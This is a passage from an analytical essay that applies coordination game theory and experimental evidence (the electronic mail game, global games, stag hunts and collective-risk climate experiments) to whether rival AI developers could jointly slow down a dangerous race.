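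At C = 35 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 45 it is a coordination game with a required confidence of 0.5, so if everyone commonly knew that C was 45, joint restraint would be an equilibrium. With the emails, the reasoning goes like this:

1. **A learns that C is 35.** A races, because racing is then best whatever B does.
2. **B receives nothing.** Either C is 35, or C is 45 and the first message got lost. The probability that C is 35 is 1/(1 + ε), or about 99% if ε is 1%. If C is 35, A is racing and restraint would cost B 1.5. If C is 45, restraint would gain B at most 0.5. So B races.
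3. **A learns that C is 45 but receives no confirmation.** Either A's message got lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and B's confirmation got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that B has the message is therefore (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). B will race if it doesn't have the message, so this is also the highest possible chance that B will restrain. It is below one half however small ε is, and A needs at least one half. So A races.
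4. **B receives the first message but no reply to its confirmation.** B now knows that C is 45. But either its confirmation got lost, in which case A is in the position just described and will race, or the confirmation arrived and A's reply got lost. The odds are the same as before, so B races.

The same argument applies to every later message. If ε is 1%, neither developer ever puts the chance that the other will restrain above about 49.7%. After a hundred messages, both know that C is 45, each knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but they still race. In Aumann's terms, a chain of situations, each of which one of the developers can't tell apart from the next, always leads back to the one where C is 35.

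Coordination fails partly because of the confirmations, and one unanswered message can do more good than any number of confirmed ones. Morris and Shin consider what happens if the first general sends a single message and the second doesn't reply. In the numerical game, A would then expect no confirmation and learn nothing from not getting one. A would think that B had the message with probability 1 − ε, or 99%. B, on receiving it, would know both that C was 45 and that A knew. The game then has an equilibrium in which A restrains whenever C is 45 and B restrains whenever it gets the message.

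Self-interest also contributes to the failure to coordinate. Morris and Shin point out that generals who could be relied on to follow a plan agreed in advance would do well even with the confirmations. Similarly, both developers would gain on average from a plan in which A always restrained at C = 45 and B restrained whenever it received a message. But A would want to abandon the plan whenever no confirmation arrived, and B would have to allow for that.

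Developers could avoid this problem by speaking in public or by not waiting for replies. But separate, slightly inaccurate estimates of the danger can have the same effect, as the next section explains, and developers may not be able to avoid those.

### Common p-belief

Now suppose that C is 48 instead of 45 when the danger is high. A still races if C is 35, and B still races if it receives nothing, but the argument fails at the third step. If A receives no confirmation, it still thinks there is nearly a 50% chance that B has the message, and the required confidence at C = 48 is only 20%. So if B restrains whenever it has the message, A should restrain too, even without confirmation. And if A restrains whenever C is 48, B should restrain when it receives the message.

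Both developers can then show restraint whenever C is 48 and the first message arrives. This equilibrium survives even if up to three in four messages get lost. The slightly worse catastrophe has made each developer willing to act on much less confidence, even though the emails are no more reliable than before.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, studied a way to measure how close people are to common knowledge. An event is *common p-belief* if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. When p is 1, this amounts to common knowledge.

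Common p-belief keeps all the levels of common knowledge but requires less confidence at each. In the electronic mail game, the developers can be certain of many levels, but at the next one their confidence drops below one half. Morris and Shin show that under this system of confirmations, the crucial fact never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more. The single unanswered message, if it arrives, makes the fact common (1 − ε)-belief.

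According to Morris and Shin, Monderer and Samet's results imply that near-common knowledge can be enough. Suppose that if the payoffs were common knowledge, joint restraint would be an equilibrium and any developer that departed from it alone would do strictly worse. Then, for some p below 1, joint restraint is still an equilibrium when the payoffs are only common p-belief.

The required p depends on the payoffs. If a general gains 1 from a successful attack and loses M from a failed one, he needs to be at least M/(M + 1) sure that the other will attack. That is 90% if M is 9 and 99% if M is 99.

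In the numerical game, a developer that knows C needs only the required confidence p\*. A developer that isn't sure of the danger needs more, because if C is 35 and its rival races, restraint lowers its payoff by 1.5. The last column of this table shows how confident it must be that C is high *and* its rival will restrain to be sure that restraint is the better choice.

| C if the danger is high | Confidence needed by a developer that knows C | Confidence needed if C might be 35 |
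|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| 45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 48 | 0.2 | 0.65 |

So developers don't need perfect common knowledge, but they may need to come fairly close to it, especially if the danger is only just bad enough to make holding back worthwhile for each developer when the others do.

Morris and Shin also show that the harm from poor communication is limited when p is below one half and everyone starts from the same probabilities. If all the developers start out 95% sure that the danger is high, there is at least a 93% chance that this will be common 0.2-belief and at least an 85% chance of common 0.4-belief, however badly they communicate. There is no such guarantee when p is one half or above, and all the figures in the table's last column are in that range. It is also not obvious that AI developers start from the same probabilities.

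### When to stop and how far to slow down

So far each developer has made a single choice between two options, but real developers would also have to decide when to stop. Morris and Shin show that timing can prevent coordination even if every message arrives. Suppose a message takes either no time or a fraction of a second, with equal probability, and the generals have no common clock. Each loses heavily for every moment he attacks alone. The first general therefore wants to wait until he is certain the second has started, and the second wants to wait until he is certain the first has. No pair of waiting times satisfies both, so neither ever attacks. Two developers who each wanted to be the second to stop would have a similar problem, though they could probably solve it by publicly naming a date.

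Choosing how far to slow down may be harder. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, the generals have retired and meet each weekend on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Both prefer to meet at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet weather. But each general's own choice of spot affects his payoff only through how close he is to the other general. One can see the weather, while the other has a forecast that is occasionally wrong.

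Suppose the forecast is wrong 5% of the time. Each general allows for the chance that the other has the wrong idea about the weather, so he wants the distance between his dry-day and wet-day locations to be only 90% of the other's. Each distance can't be smaller than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both generals to go to the same spot whatever the weather. This is true however accurate the forecast is, unless it is perfect.

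Developers who tried to match one another's pace and adjust it finely to the danger might likewise end up not adjusting it at all. They could still coordinate on a simple choice between stopping and continuing despite small doubts, which is a point in favour of von Wendt's "red lines". But the example assumes that neither general has his own reason to respond to the weather. A developer with its own reasons to become more cautious as the danger grew would still slow down somewhat.

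### Butchers, bakers and loudspeakers

Most people don't reason through dozens of levels of knowledge, so experiments are a better guide to what they do. Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker ran four experiments with a total of 1,033 people for *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

In the online game that Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes, participants played butchers and bakers, who could work together by making hot dogs and the buns to go with them. The researchers varied what players knew about the benefits of working together:

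- **Private knowledge:** the player knew that working together could pay more, but not what the partner knew.
- **Secondary knowledge:** the player also knew that the partner knew.
- **Tertiary knowledge:** the player also knew that the partner knew that the player knew.
- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker announced the information to everyone.

Thomas told the Harvard Gazette that about 15% of people tried to work together with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The private-knowledge figure stayed at about 15% when the researchers varied the payoffs or the number of people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports similar figures from a 2016 talk by Pinker: about 10%, just under half and about 90%.

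Players who reasoned like the developers in the electronic mail game would have worked alone in both shared-knowledge conditions. A baker with secondary knowledge, for instance, knows that the butcher has only private knowledge and so will probably not make hot dogs. About half of the players tried to cooperate anyway, which is encouraging because it suggests that people don't always talk themselves out of cooperating. But if a developer's rival were as likely to show restraint as these players were to cooperate, shared knowledge would only just be enough at C = 45. At C = 42, where the required confidence is 0.8, developers would need common knowledge, which the loudspeaker provided in the experiment.

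*Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* concludes from this research that people are "highly sensitive" to whether knowledge is common or merely shared. The newer experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people are also prone to mistakes. In one experiment, 60 people read stories about two characters, Edward and Sally, and judged what Edward was thinking. When both characters had openly witnessed an event such as a car crash, readers were on average 88% certain that Edward knew of it. They were still 73% certain of a belief six levels deep (Edward knows that Sally knows that he knows, and so on).

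Participants also considered a belief 18 levels deep, which nobody could follow. In a second experiment, 57 people watched a cartoon about a coffee spill in a library, and 90% agreed that such a belief was justified if Edward and Sally had seen the spill in full view of each other. But 18% agreed even if neither had any idea that the other had seen it. Two of the three researchers also credited characters with a level of belief that the story didn't support, until the third noticed. AI developers could similarly mistake their fears for common knowledge, and a developer that did might hold back alone.

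How plainly people speak can also matter. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which Pinker and James Lee asked people to judge what the characters in a story believed after one made a sexual overture. Participants grew less certain with each level of belief about belief if he hinted, but stayed certain at every level if he asked outright. A company head who vaguely mentions "risks" may therefore create less common knowledge than one who says the company's own product could kill everyone, even if listeners guess that both mean the same thing.

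These experiments are weak evidence of how people behave when the stakes are high. Participants played for small sums, had no reason to dispute the payoffs, and got no prize for beating the other player. A baker who worked alone earned the same whether or not the butcher tried to cooperate, but a developer that races alone may get far ahead of a rival that trusted it.

### Knowing the danger and expecting restraint

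Suppose the developers overcome all these difficulties, and it becomes common knowledge that C is 45. Everyone then knows that joint restraint would give each developer 6 and a joint race would give each −4. Both may still race. If A expects B to race, A gets −4 by racing and −4.5 by restraining, so it races. A can expect this without thinking B ignorant or reckless, because B would race for the same reason if it expected A to. Each would then be right about what the other would do, and both would understand the danger.

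Developers can therefore have common knowledge of the danger without having common knowledge that others will show restraint. If C is between 40 and 50, common knowledge of the danger doesn't settle what they do, because each developer's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Outside that range, common knowledge is unnecessary, since each developer needs to know only its own payoffs to decide.

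The couple in the department store may know every floor, but each still needs a reason to expect the other on a particular one. In Lewis's theory of conventions, people who follow a convention have common knowledge that they prefer to follow that particular equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers and social scientists have made only "limited progress" in explaining how people acquire the common knowledge that would justify following an equilibrium.

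The loudspeaker in the experiments announced only that working together could be profitable, and most people responded by doing so. Developers might respond to a public warning in the same way, but they would first need to agree on what restraint meant, because "slowing down dangerous research" is more open to interpretation than the experiments' task of making hot dog buns.

The developers could also promise to hold back. But at C = 45, a developer that intends to race gets 5.5 if its rival restrains and −4 if its rival races, so it gains from falsely promising restraint if the rival believes it and restrains. A baker who meant to work alone, by contrast, would gain nothing by misleading the butcher.

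## Public signals when each developer also has private doubts

In the electronic mail game, C had only two possible values and one developer knew which was right. Real developers are more likely to have rough estimates of C, based on their own tests and researchers' judgement, and to know that a rival's estimate may differ slightly. Economists call this a *global game*, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small error of its own and doesn't see what the others saw. These errors can determine whether developers race, even if every estimate is nearly right.

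### Reasoning from both ends

If C were common knowledge, joint restraint would be an equilibrium at any value from 40 up, and a joint race would be one at any value up to 50. Suppose instead that each developer has only its own estimate of C, which is as likely to be too high as too low and has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1. The case for racing then spreads upwards from 40:

1. **Estimates below 40.** The developer races, because it expects racing to be better whatever its rival does.
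2. **An estimate of 41.** The developer needs to be 90% confident of its rival's restraint. But there is a 24% chance that the rival's own estimate is below 40, in which case the rival races. So the developer can be at most 76% confident, and it races. The same is true at any estimate below about 41.5.
3. **An estimate of 42.** The developer needs to be 80% confident. It knows that the rival will race on any estimate below 41.5, and there is a 36% chance of that. It can be at most 64% confident, so it races too.
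4. **Estimates up to 45.** Each further step rules out restraint at slightly higher estimates, and the steps shrink as they approach 45.

The case for restraint spreads down from 50 in the same way. A developer with an estimate of 49 needs to be only 10% confident that its rival will show restraint. There is a 24% chance that the rival's estimate is above 50, where restraint is best whatever the other developer does, so the developer at 49 shows restraint. The same reasoning then applies to lower estimates, step by step, approaching 45. A developer whose estimate is exactly 45 thinks its rival's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it has exactly the 50% confidence it needs. In the only equilibrium left, each developer shows restraint if its estimate is above 45 and races if it is below.

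The calculation follows an example from Carlsson and van Damme that Morris and Shin (2000) retell in *Global Games*. If the typical error were 0.1 instead of 1, the argument would take more steps but still end at 45. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that in two-player games with two choices, vanishingly small errors force the players towards the *risk-dominant* choice. In the numerical game, that is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or not.

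If C is 43 and both developers' estimates are within a tenth of that, they race and get −3.6 each, even though both are practically certain that joint restraint would give them 6 each and that neither would gain by breaking it. If C is 47, the same kind of doubt rules out the race. Private doubts therefore help the proposal when the required confidence is below one half and defeat it when it is above one half.

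Few executives would reason through these steps, but they may not have to. Morris and Shin show that in a game with many players, the equilibrium choice is the best one for someone who thinks every possible share of cooperators is equally likely. With two developers, this means assuming the rival has a 50% chance of cooperating, which someone with no idea what the rival will do might assume anyway.

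The favorable result above 45 depends on some level of danger at which a developer would hold back even if its rival raced. In the second version of the numerical game, where a second racer adds no risk, no such level exists. The argument from below still works in that version and, if the errors are small, rules out restraint until C reaches about 90, where the required confidence falls to one half. But nothing rules out the race above 90, because the argument from above has no starting point.

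### Adding a public estimate

Now suppose a scientific panel publishes its own estimate of C, and each developer knows the other has read it. The size of the effect depends on how accurate the published estimate is compared with the private ones.

The usual measure of accuracy is *precision*, which is one divided by the square of the typical error. Economists often study the question with a "regime-change" game, in which an attack on a government or a currency succeeds only if enough people join it. That game has a single equilibrium, whatever the public signal turns out to be, provided that

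public precision ÷ √(private precision) ≤ √(2π), or about 2.5.

The same condition guarantees a single equilibrium in the numerical game if ten points of C count as one unit, though Morris and Shin's exact limit for these payoffs is somewhat looser. Because of the square root, private estimates must improve faster than the public one to keep the equilibrium unique. If the panel's typical error is 2 points, the guarantee holds for private errors of up to 1 point, but if the panel halves its error, that limit falls to a quarter of a point.

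The table applies Morris and Shin's exact formula to developers whose private estimates have a typical error of 2. Each developer combines its own estimate with the panel's, and each entry is the level that this combined estimate must exceed for the developer to choose restraint. Two entries mean two equilibria. (A third lies between them, but it is unstable.)

| Panel's estimate of C | Panel's typical error is 10 | Panel's typical error is 2 | Panel's typical error is 1 |
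|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 45.1 | 50.0 | 40.0 or 50.0 |
| 45 | 45.0 | 40.3 or 49.7 | 40.0 or 50.0 |
| 47 | 44.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 or 50.0 |

A vague report hardly moves the cutoff from 45, but one as accurate as the developers' own tests can determine whether they race. If such a report puts C at 43, even a developer whose own tests put it at 55 will race. Combining the two figures gives that developer an estimate of 49, at which it would prefer to hold back if its rival did too. It races because it expects its rival's estimate to be much nearer 43.

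With the most accurate report, joint restraint is again possible at 43, where private doubts had ruled it out, because neither developer can still imagine a chain of doubts leading down to 40. But racing is also an equilibrium, even at 47, where the less accurate report would have led both developers to hold back. A precise public warning therefore makes joint restraint possible but does not ensure it, and it can remove a guarantee of restraint that a vaguer warning would have provided.

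It is hard to say which column AI developers are in. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists two criticisms of this kind of model that apply here. First, situations generate their own public signals, such as market prices, which can bring back multiple equilibria. Developers all see one another's product launches and, in some cases, share prices. Second, researchers may not know what the model's "noisy signals" correspond to in real life. Nobody has measured the precision of a developer's private view of catastrophe.

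### When the public signal is wrong

The public warnings that von Wendt hopes for could also mislead. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) call public information "a double-edged instrument" because people rationally give it more weight than its accuracy deserves.

In their model, each player picks a point on a scale and wants to be close both to the truth and to the other players. For developers, the scale could represent how cautious they are. Let r be the weight a developer gives to matching the others, and suppose that the public estimate and the developer's private estimate are equally precise. A developer that cares only about the truth averages the two. One that also cares about matching gives the public estimate a weight of 1/(2 − r), because the public estimate better predicts what the others will do. If r is 0.75, that weight is 80%.

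Suppose the danger is 45 on this scale, private estimates are right on average, and the public estimate is mistakenly 41. Developers that averaged the public and private estimates would choose a caution level around 43. With r at 0.75, they choose 41.8 on average, although nobody has reasoned badly. Morris and Shin add that if private information is costly, players who will mostly ignore it have less reason to acquire it. By the same logic, developers that follow a public consensus might spend less on testing for dangers it omits.

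Central banks and statistical agencies already face this problem. According to Morris and Shin, Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were making financial markets too volatile. Their rule of thumb is that when people are already well informed, officials should publish only very precise information.

In the model, publishing an estimate is worse than silence only if the estimate's precision is less than 2r − 1 times that of a private estimate, which is half when r is 0.75. A public estimate at least as precise as each developer's own is always an improvement. Svensson (2005), in a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model favours transparency. Morris and Shin also assume that the benefits of matching are zero-sum, so society gains nothing when people coordinate. But in a coordination game, developers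 gain a lot from joint restraint, which is a further reason to publish.

The strong reaction to public information doesn't depend on that assumption. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found it in a broad class of games in which players want to do more of something when others do. But people seem to react less strongly than the theory implies. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, found that participants in an experiment based on the 2002 model gave public signals more weight than private ones, but less than the equilibrium predicts.

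In the numerical game, false reassurance is worse for the developers than a false alarm. Suppose C is really 47, but a panel as accurate as the developers' own tests puts it at 43. Both developers will almost certainly race, and get −4.4 each instead of 6. If the panel reports 47 when C is 43, they will almost certainly hold back and get 6 each. Neither can get more than 5 when both race, so a false alarm that both heed can't leave them worse off than racing would. It could still deprive everyone else of the benefits of faster progress, and people might be slower to believe the next warning.

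### Thresholds in the laboratory

In theory, then, behaviour should be less predictable when information is public than when it is private. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, found only small differences between the two. An earlier version of the paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers ran 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 people. Participants chose between a safe option, which paid 20 or 50 points, and a risky one, which paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. Y ranged from 10 to 90, and when it was higher, fewer people had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In the more demanding version of the game, the risky option required nine people when Y was 44 and six when Y was 56. In 13 sessions, the researchers told everyone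 Y. In the other 12, each person got a private hint about Y that could be wrong by up to 10. Participants in all sessions made ten choices in each of 16 rounds and saw the results after every round.

The risky option resembles restraint because it is better for everyone if enough people choose it, but bad for anyone who chooses it when too few others do. The table gives the value of Y at which the risky option began to succeed in the more demanding version.

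| | Safe option pays 20 | Safe option pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold for the group | 20 | 50 |
| Global-game prediction with private hints | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Observed with private hints | 44.2 | 54.7 |
| Observed with public information | 40.5 | 52.8 |

When the safe option paid 20, participants behaved much as the theory predicts. When it paid 50, they took the joint risk far more readily than predicted and came close to the best outcome for the group. Across all versions, public information lowered the threshold by about 2.5 points, which raised the risky option's chance of success by about three percentage points. Heinemann and colleagues found no sign that public information made behaviour erratic.

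This may be compatible with the butcher and baker experiments, where a loudspeaker announcement made a very large difference. Those players often didn't know whether their partner had heard of the opportunity at all, whereas Heinemann's participants all knew the rules and how the hints worked, and had many rounds to learn what the others did. AI developers probably resemble Heinemann's participants in knowing their options, but they may not get 16 rounds to learn from.

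The simple two-player stag hunt has been studied more extensively. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants, who couldn't communicate and didn't keep the same partner throughout. In most versions, a player needed to be 67% to 80% confident that the other would hunt the stag before doing the same.

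The lower the required confidence, the more people hunted the stag, and this relationship grew stronger with experience. But there was no sharp switch at 50%. In versions requiring between 50% and 90% confidence, the share hunting the stag by the eighth round ranged from zero to 90%. Some sessions reached perfect cooperation even though the hare was risk-dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment in which people played 16 games at a time, and concluded that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to cooperate. So the cutoff of C = 45 is better read as a point around which restraint becomes more likely than as a strict boundary between racing and restraint.

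### Games in which the lowest effort decides

Groups do much worse when one careless member can spoil the result for everyone, as in Polborn's model. The classic experiment is in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Devetag and Ortmann (2006) describe it in *When and Why?*, a survey of research on coordination failure.

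In an experiment, groups of 14 to 16 people repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and each person's payoff depended on their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. Each person earned 1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only 0.10. All seven levels are equilibria, and participants knew the payoffs, but the groups quickly fell to the worst one. In some sessions, the researchers temporarily removed the cost of choosing more than the minimum. People soon reached the best outcome, but their choices fell again when the cost returned.

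Group size explains much of this. If the only choices are 7 and 1, a player should choose 7 when she is at least 50% confident that everyone else will, the same threshold as at C = 45. With one partner, she needs to be only 50% confident in that person, but with 14 others who decide independently, she must be about 95% confident in each.

In van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, pairs who stayed together reached the best outcome, but pairs who kept changing partners did not. Other researchers later saw groups of 6 to 14 slide away from the best outcome too. Di Girolamo and Drouvelis (2015), in *The role of gender composition and size of the group*, compared groups of three and six and also found that size had a significant effect. It therefore matters whether the relevant group is two leading companies or every company and state that might catch up with them.

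### What leads people to the better equilibrium

Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude from dozens of later experiments that coordination failure is probably "the exception rather than the rule". Some of the remedies they describe would be open to developers:

- **Keeping the same partners.** In one stag hunt, 60% of people took the risk in the first round if they knew they would stay with the same partner, and 30% did if partners would change.
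- **Starting small.** Large groups can cooperate if they grow slowly from small ones that already do, and newcomers know the group's history.
- **Moving in small steps.** With 101 effort levels instead of seven, and more rounds, groups tended to creep upwards.
- **Making cooperation pay more.** People coordinate more often when the best outcome is clearly better than the safe one.

A few developers that deal with one another for years and begin with modest, visible steps would have most of these advantages. This makes the third premise more plausible than the 1990 experiment alone suggests. But Devetag and Ortmann acknowledge that researchers have paid little attention to whether such results hold outside the laboratory. And small steps help only if an early mistake is survivable.

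Talking beforehand is among the most effective remedies. In a stag hunt that Russell Cooper and colleagues ran in 1992, players earned 1,000 each if both took the risk, a player who took it alone earned nothing, and the safe choice always earned 800. Taking the risk therefore required 80% confidence that the other player would too, as it does at C = 42 in the numerical game. Without communication, players usually failed to coordinate. One-way messages helped somewhat, and two-way messages eliminated the failures. In a similar game, a recommendation from the experimenter to take the risk was enough if it was common knowledge or nearly so. A public call for developers to take a specific step might therefore achieve more than another public warning about the danger.

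However, in both of those games the safe choice gave the same payoff whatever the other player did, so nobody had a reason to lie. Aumann conjectured in 1990 that talk would be much less useful if players who made the safe choice gained when others took the risk, since everybody would then promise to cooperate whatever they intended. Devetag and Ortmann cite two later experiments that support his conjecture. The numerical game meets his condition, because a racing developer gains from a false promise of restraint.

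## Experiments on groups facing a shared disaster

In most of the laboratory games described so far, players who fail to coordinate earn less than they could have. In a *collective-risk* game, they may all lose most of their money, which is closer to the danger that worries AI developers. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reported the original experiment.

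Researchers put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they all lost what they had left with a probability the researchers had told them in advance. Ten groups played at each probability.

| Probability of loss if the group fails | Payoff if everyone pays €20 | Expected payoff if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
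|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At 10%, even a group that agreed on everything would have done better to keep its money and take the chance, so those groups weren't failing to coordinate. At 50%, paying brought no gain on average. Paying one's share was clearly worthwhile only at 90%, provided the others paid theirs, and there half the groups succeeded and the rest fell just short. So a grave danger that everybody understands makes joint restraint much more likely, but nowhere near certain.

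### Unequal players and promises nobody has to keep

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, repeated the game at 50% with 240 students, but a computer made the payments for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it paid €2 per round for each player. In the unequal groups, it paid €4 per round for each of three "poor" players and nothing for the three "rich" ones. Both kinds of group had €36 in the account when the students took over. In some groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they intended to pay.

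| | No pledges | Non-binding pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal groups** | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| **Unequal groups** | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

Even without pledges, the equal groups did better than groups facing the same risk in the 2008 experiment. The money already in the account may have helped, since reaching the target now left each player with €20, compared with an expected €17 from giving up.

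If everyone in an unequal group paid the same from then on, a rich player would end up with €26 and a poor one with €14, the same amount the poor player could expect on average if nobody paid anything more. The poor therefore had no financial reason to cooperate unless the rich paid more than an equal share. In successful groups the rich did, and they started early, paying an average of €3.17 in the first free round compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. Afterwards, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more.

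AI developers may have a similar problem. If a leading company proposes that everyone stop where they are, the deal is worse for its rivals than for itself, so it might have to give up more than they do to reach an agreement.

The pledges were not binding, but players largely kept them. After the second announcement, the equal groups pledged an average of €29.60 for the last three rounds and paid €30. With only ten groups of each type, the benefit of pledging is uncertain, and even the rise from two successes to six could fairly easily be chance. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, which reports a later experiment, also found that communication improved results, though it had no effect on genuine free riders.

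### Why it matters where the danger begins

All the players in these games knew that €120 would keep them safe, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players know that a threshold for disaster exists but not where it is.

Ten players could each buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

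When everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips, the game is a coordination game, because everyone buying 15 chips and everyone buying none are both equilibria. If nine players buy 15 each, the tenth can spend €6 on another 15 and avoid losing €15. Buying one fewer would save her €1 but lose her the €15. If nobody else buys any, she can't reach 150 alone, so she does best to buy none.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely:

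1. **An expensive chip isn't worth its price to the buyer.** Between 100 and 200, each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and she also gets the usual €0.05, but the chip costs her €1.
2. **It is worth its price to the group.** The same €0.20 goes to all ten players, which makes €2. The best plan for the group is for everyone to buy all 20 chips and remove the danger altogether.
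3. **The cheap chips don't help either.** If nobody buys expensive chips, the group can buy at most 100, which gives no protection. A cheap chip then costs €0.10 and returns €0.05.

The disaster is just as bad as before, but no single chip makes much difference to whether it happens. The only equilibrium is for nobody to buy any chips, even though they would all be better off buying 20 each, so Barrett and Dannenberg call this a prisoner's dilemma.

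They tested this on 400 students, who each proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of them binding. When the threshold and the loss were both known, eight of ten groups avoided disaster. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. Among the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, disaster was certain for 16 and at least 80% likely for the other four, and it struck all 20.

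Players who don't know how bad a disaster would be can evidently still cooperate to avoid it, at least when even the mildest version is worth avoiding. That is encouraging for developers who disagree about whether losing control of an AI would mean extinction or something less. But the players who didn't know the threshold all knew that disaster was possible and roughly how much they would lose, and this did little to help them avoid it. Agreeing that a catastrophe is possible therefore helps a group avoid it much less than agreeing on where it begins.

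Two of the groups that knew the threshold also failed. In each, one player had paid far less than pledged.

### How much uncertainty is too much

By the same reasoning, if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range W chips wide, an expensive chip within that range is worth €15/W + €0.05 to its buyer. That is more than its €1 price only if W is below about 15.8. In general, the range can be no wider than the loss from disaster divided by the net cost of one more unit of effort if it is to allow cooperation.

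*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared five ranges centred on 150, testing each with ten groups of ten players. The table shows how many groups were certain to avoid disaster and how many players paid at least what they had pledged.

| Possible thresholds | Width | Certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
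|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155 chips, the six groups that fell short still had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster. With a range of 140 to 160, no group escaped. Groups could tolerate an uncertainty of 5 chips either way but not 10, much as the theory predicted.

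The dividing line depends on the stakes, so the result doesn't imply that developers must know the threshold for catastrophe to within a few per cent. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would be at about 158 chips, and even the widest range in the experiment would leave the players in a coordination game. A developer that expects to die in a catastrophe has far more at stake, relative to what it would give up by being a little more cautious, than these students did. The result is more worrying in the case of developers that expect a catastrophe to harm mostly other people.

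In another respect, the experiment is easier than the problem AI developers face. Players' chips are added together, so a generous player can make up for one who gives little. But if one developer builds an uncontrollable AI, its rivals' extra caution may do nothing to help.

### Warnings that narrow the range

Von Wendt hoped that research and minor accidents would show developers where the danger lies. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested something similar. They gave 240 people $40 each and had them play a ten-round game like the one from 2008, in groups of six. If a group missed the target, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the target was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through the game, some of these groups received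 an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What the group knew | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 61% |

The vaguer warning didn't help. The precise one increased what people paid, but with ten groups of each type, the rise from 42% to 61% wasn't statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132 needed to be completely safe, although this would have cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of $120. Most seem to have aimed for the middle of the range and accepted the remaining risk.

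Uncertainty reduced cooperation less here than in the chip experiments. Groups that only ever learned that the threshold was between $0 and $240 still paid about $101 on average, though self-interest alone would have led them to pay about $11. Players in this game could watch one another for ten rounds, and because the range started at zero, every dollar they paid lowered the chance of disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. So vague warnings of catastrophe may encourage more cooperation than a belief that AI's harms will grow only gradually.

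AI developers are worse informed than any of these players, who knew the odds. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, groups in some experiments do even worse when they don't know how likely each threshold is, but other experiments show no significant difference.

Somebody would also have to pay for research that could narrow the range of possible thresholds. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, count AI among these dilemmas and model people who can pay to learn the threshold. To someone who cares only about her own payoff, the information is never worth more than the cost of cooperating, because it can only affect whether she cooperates. If buyers share what they learn with their group, cooperation takes hold at lower levels of risk.

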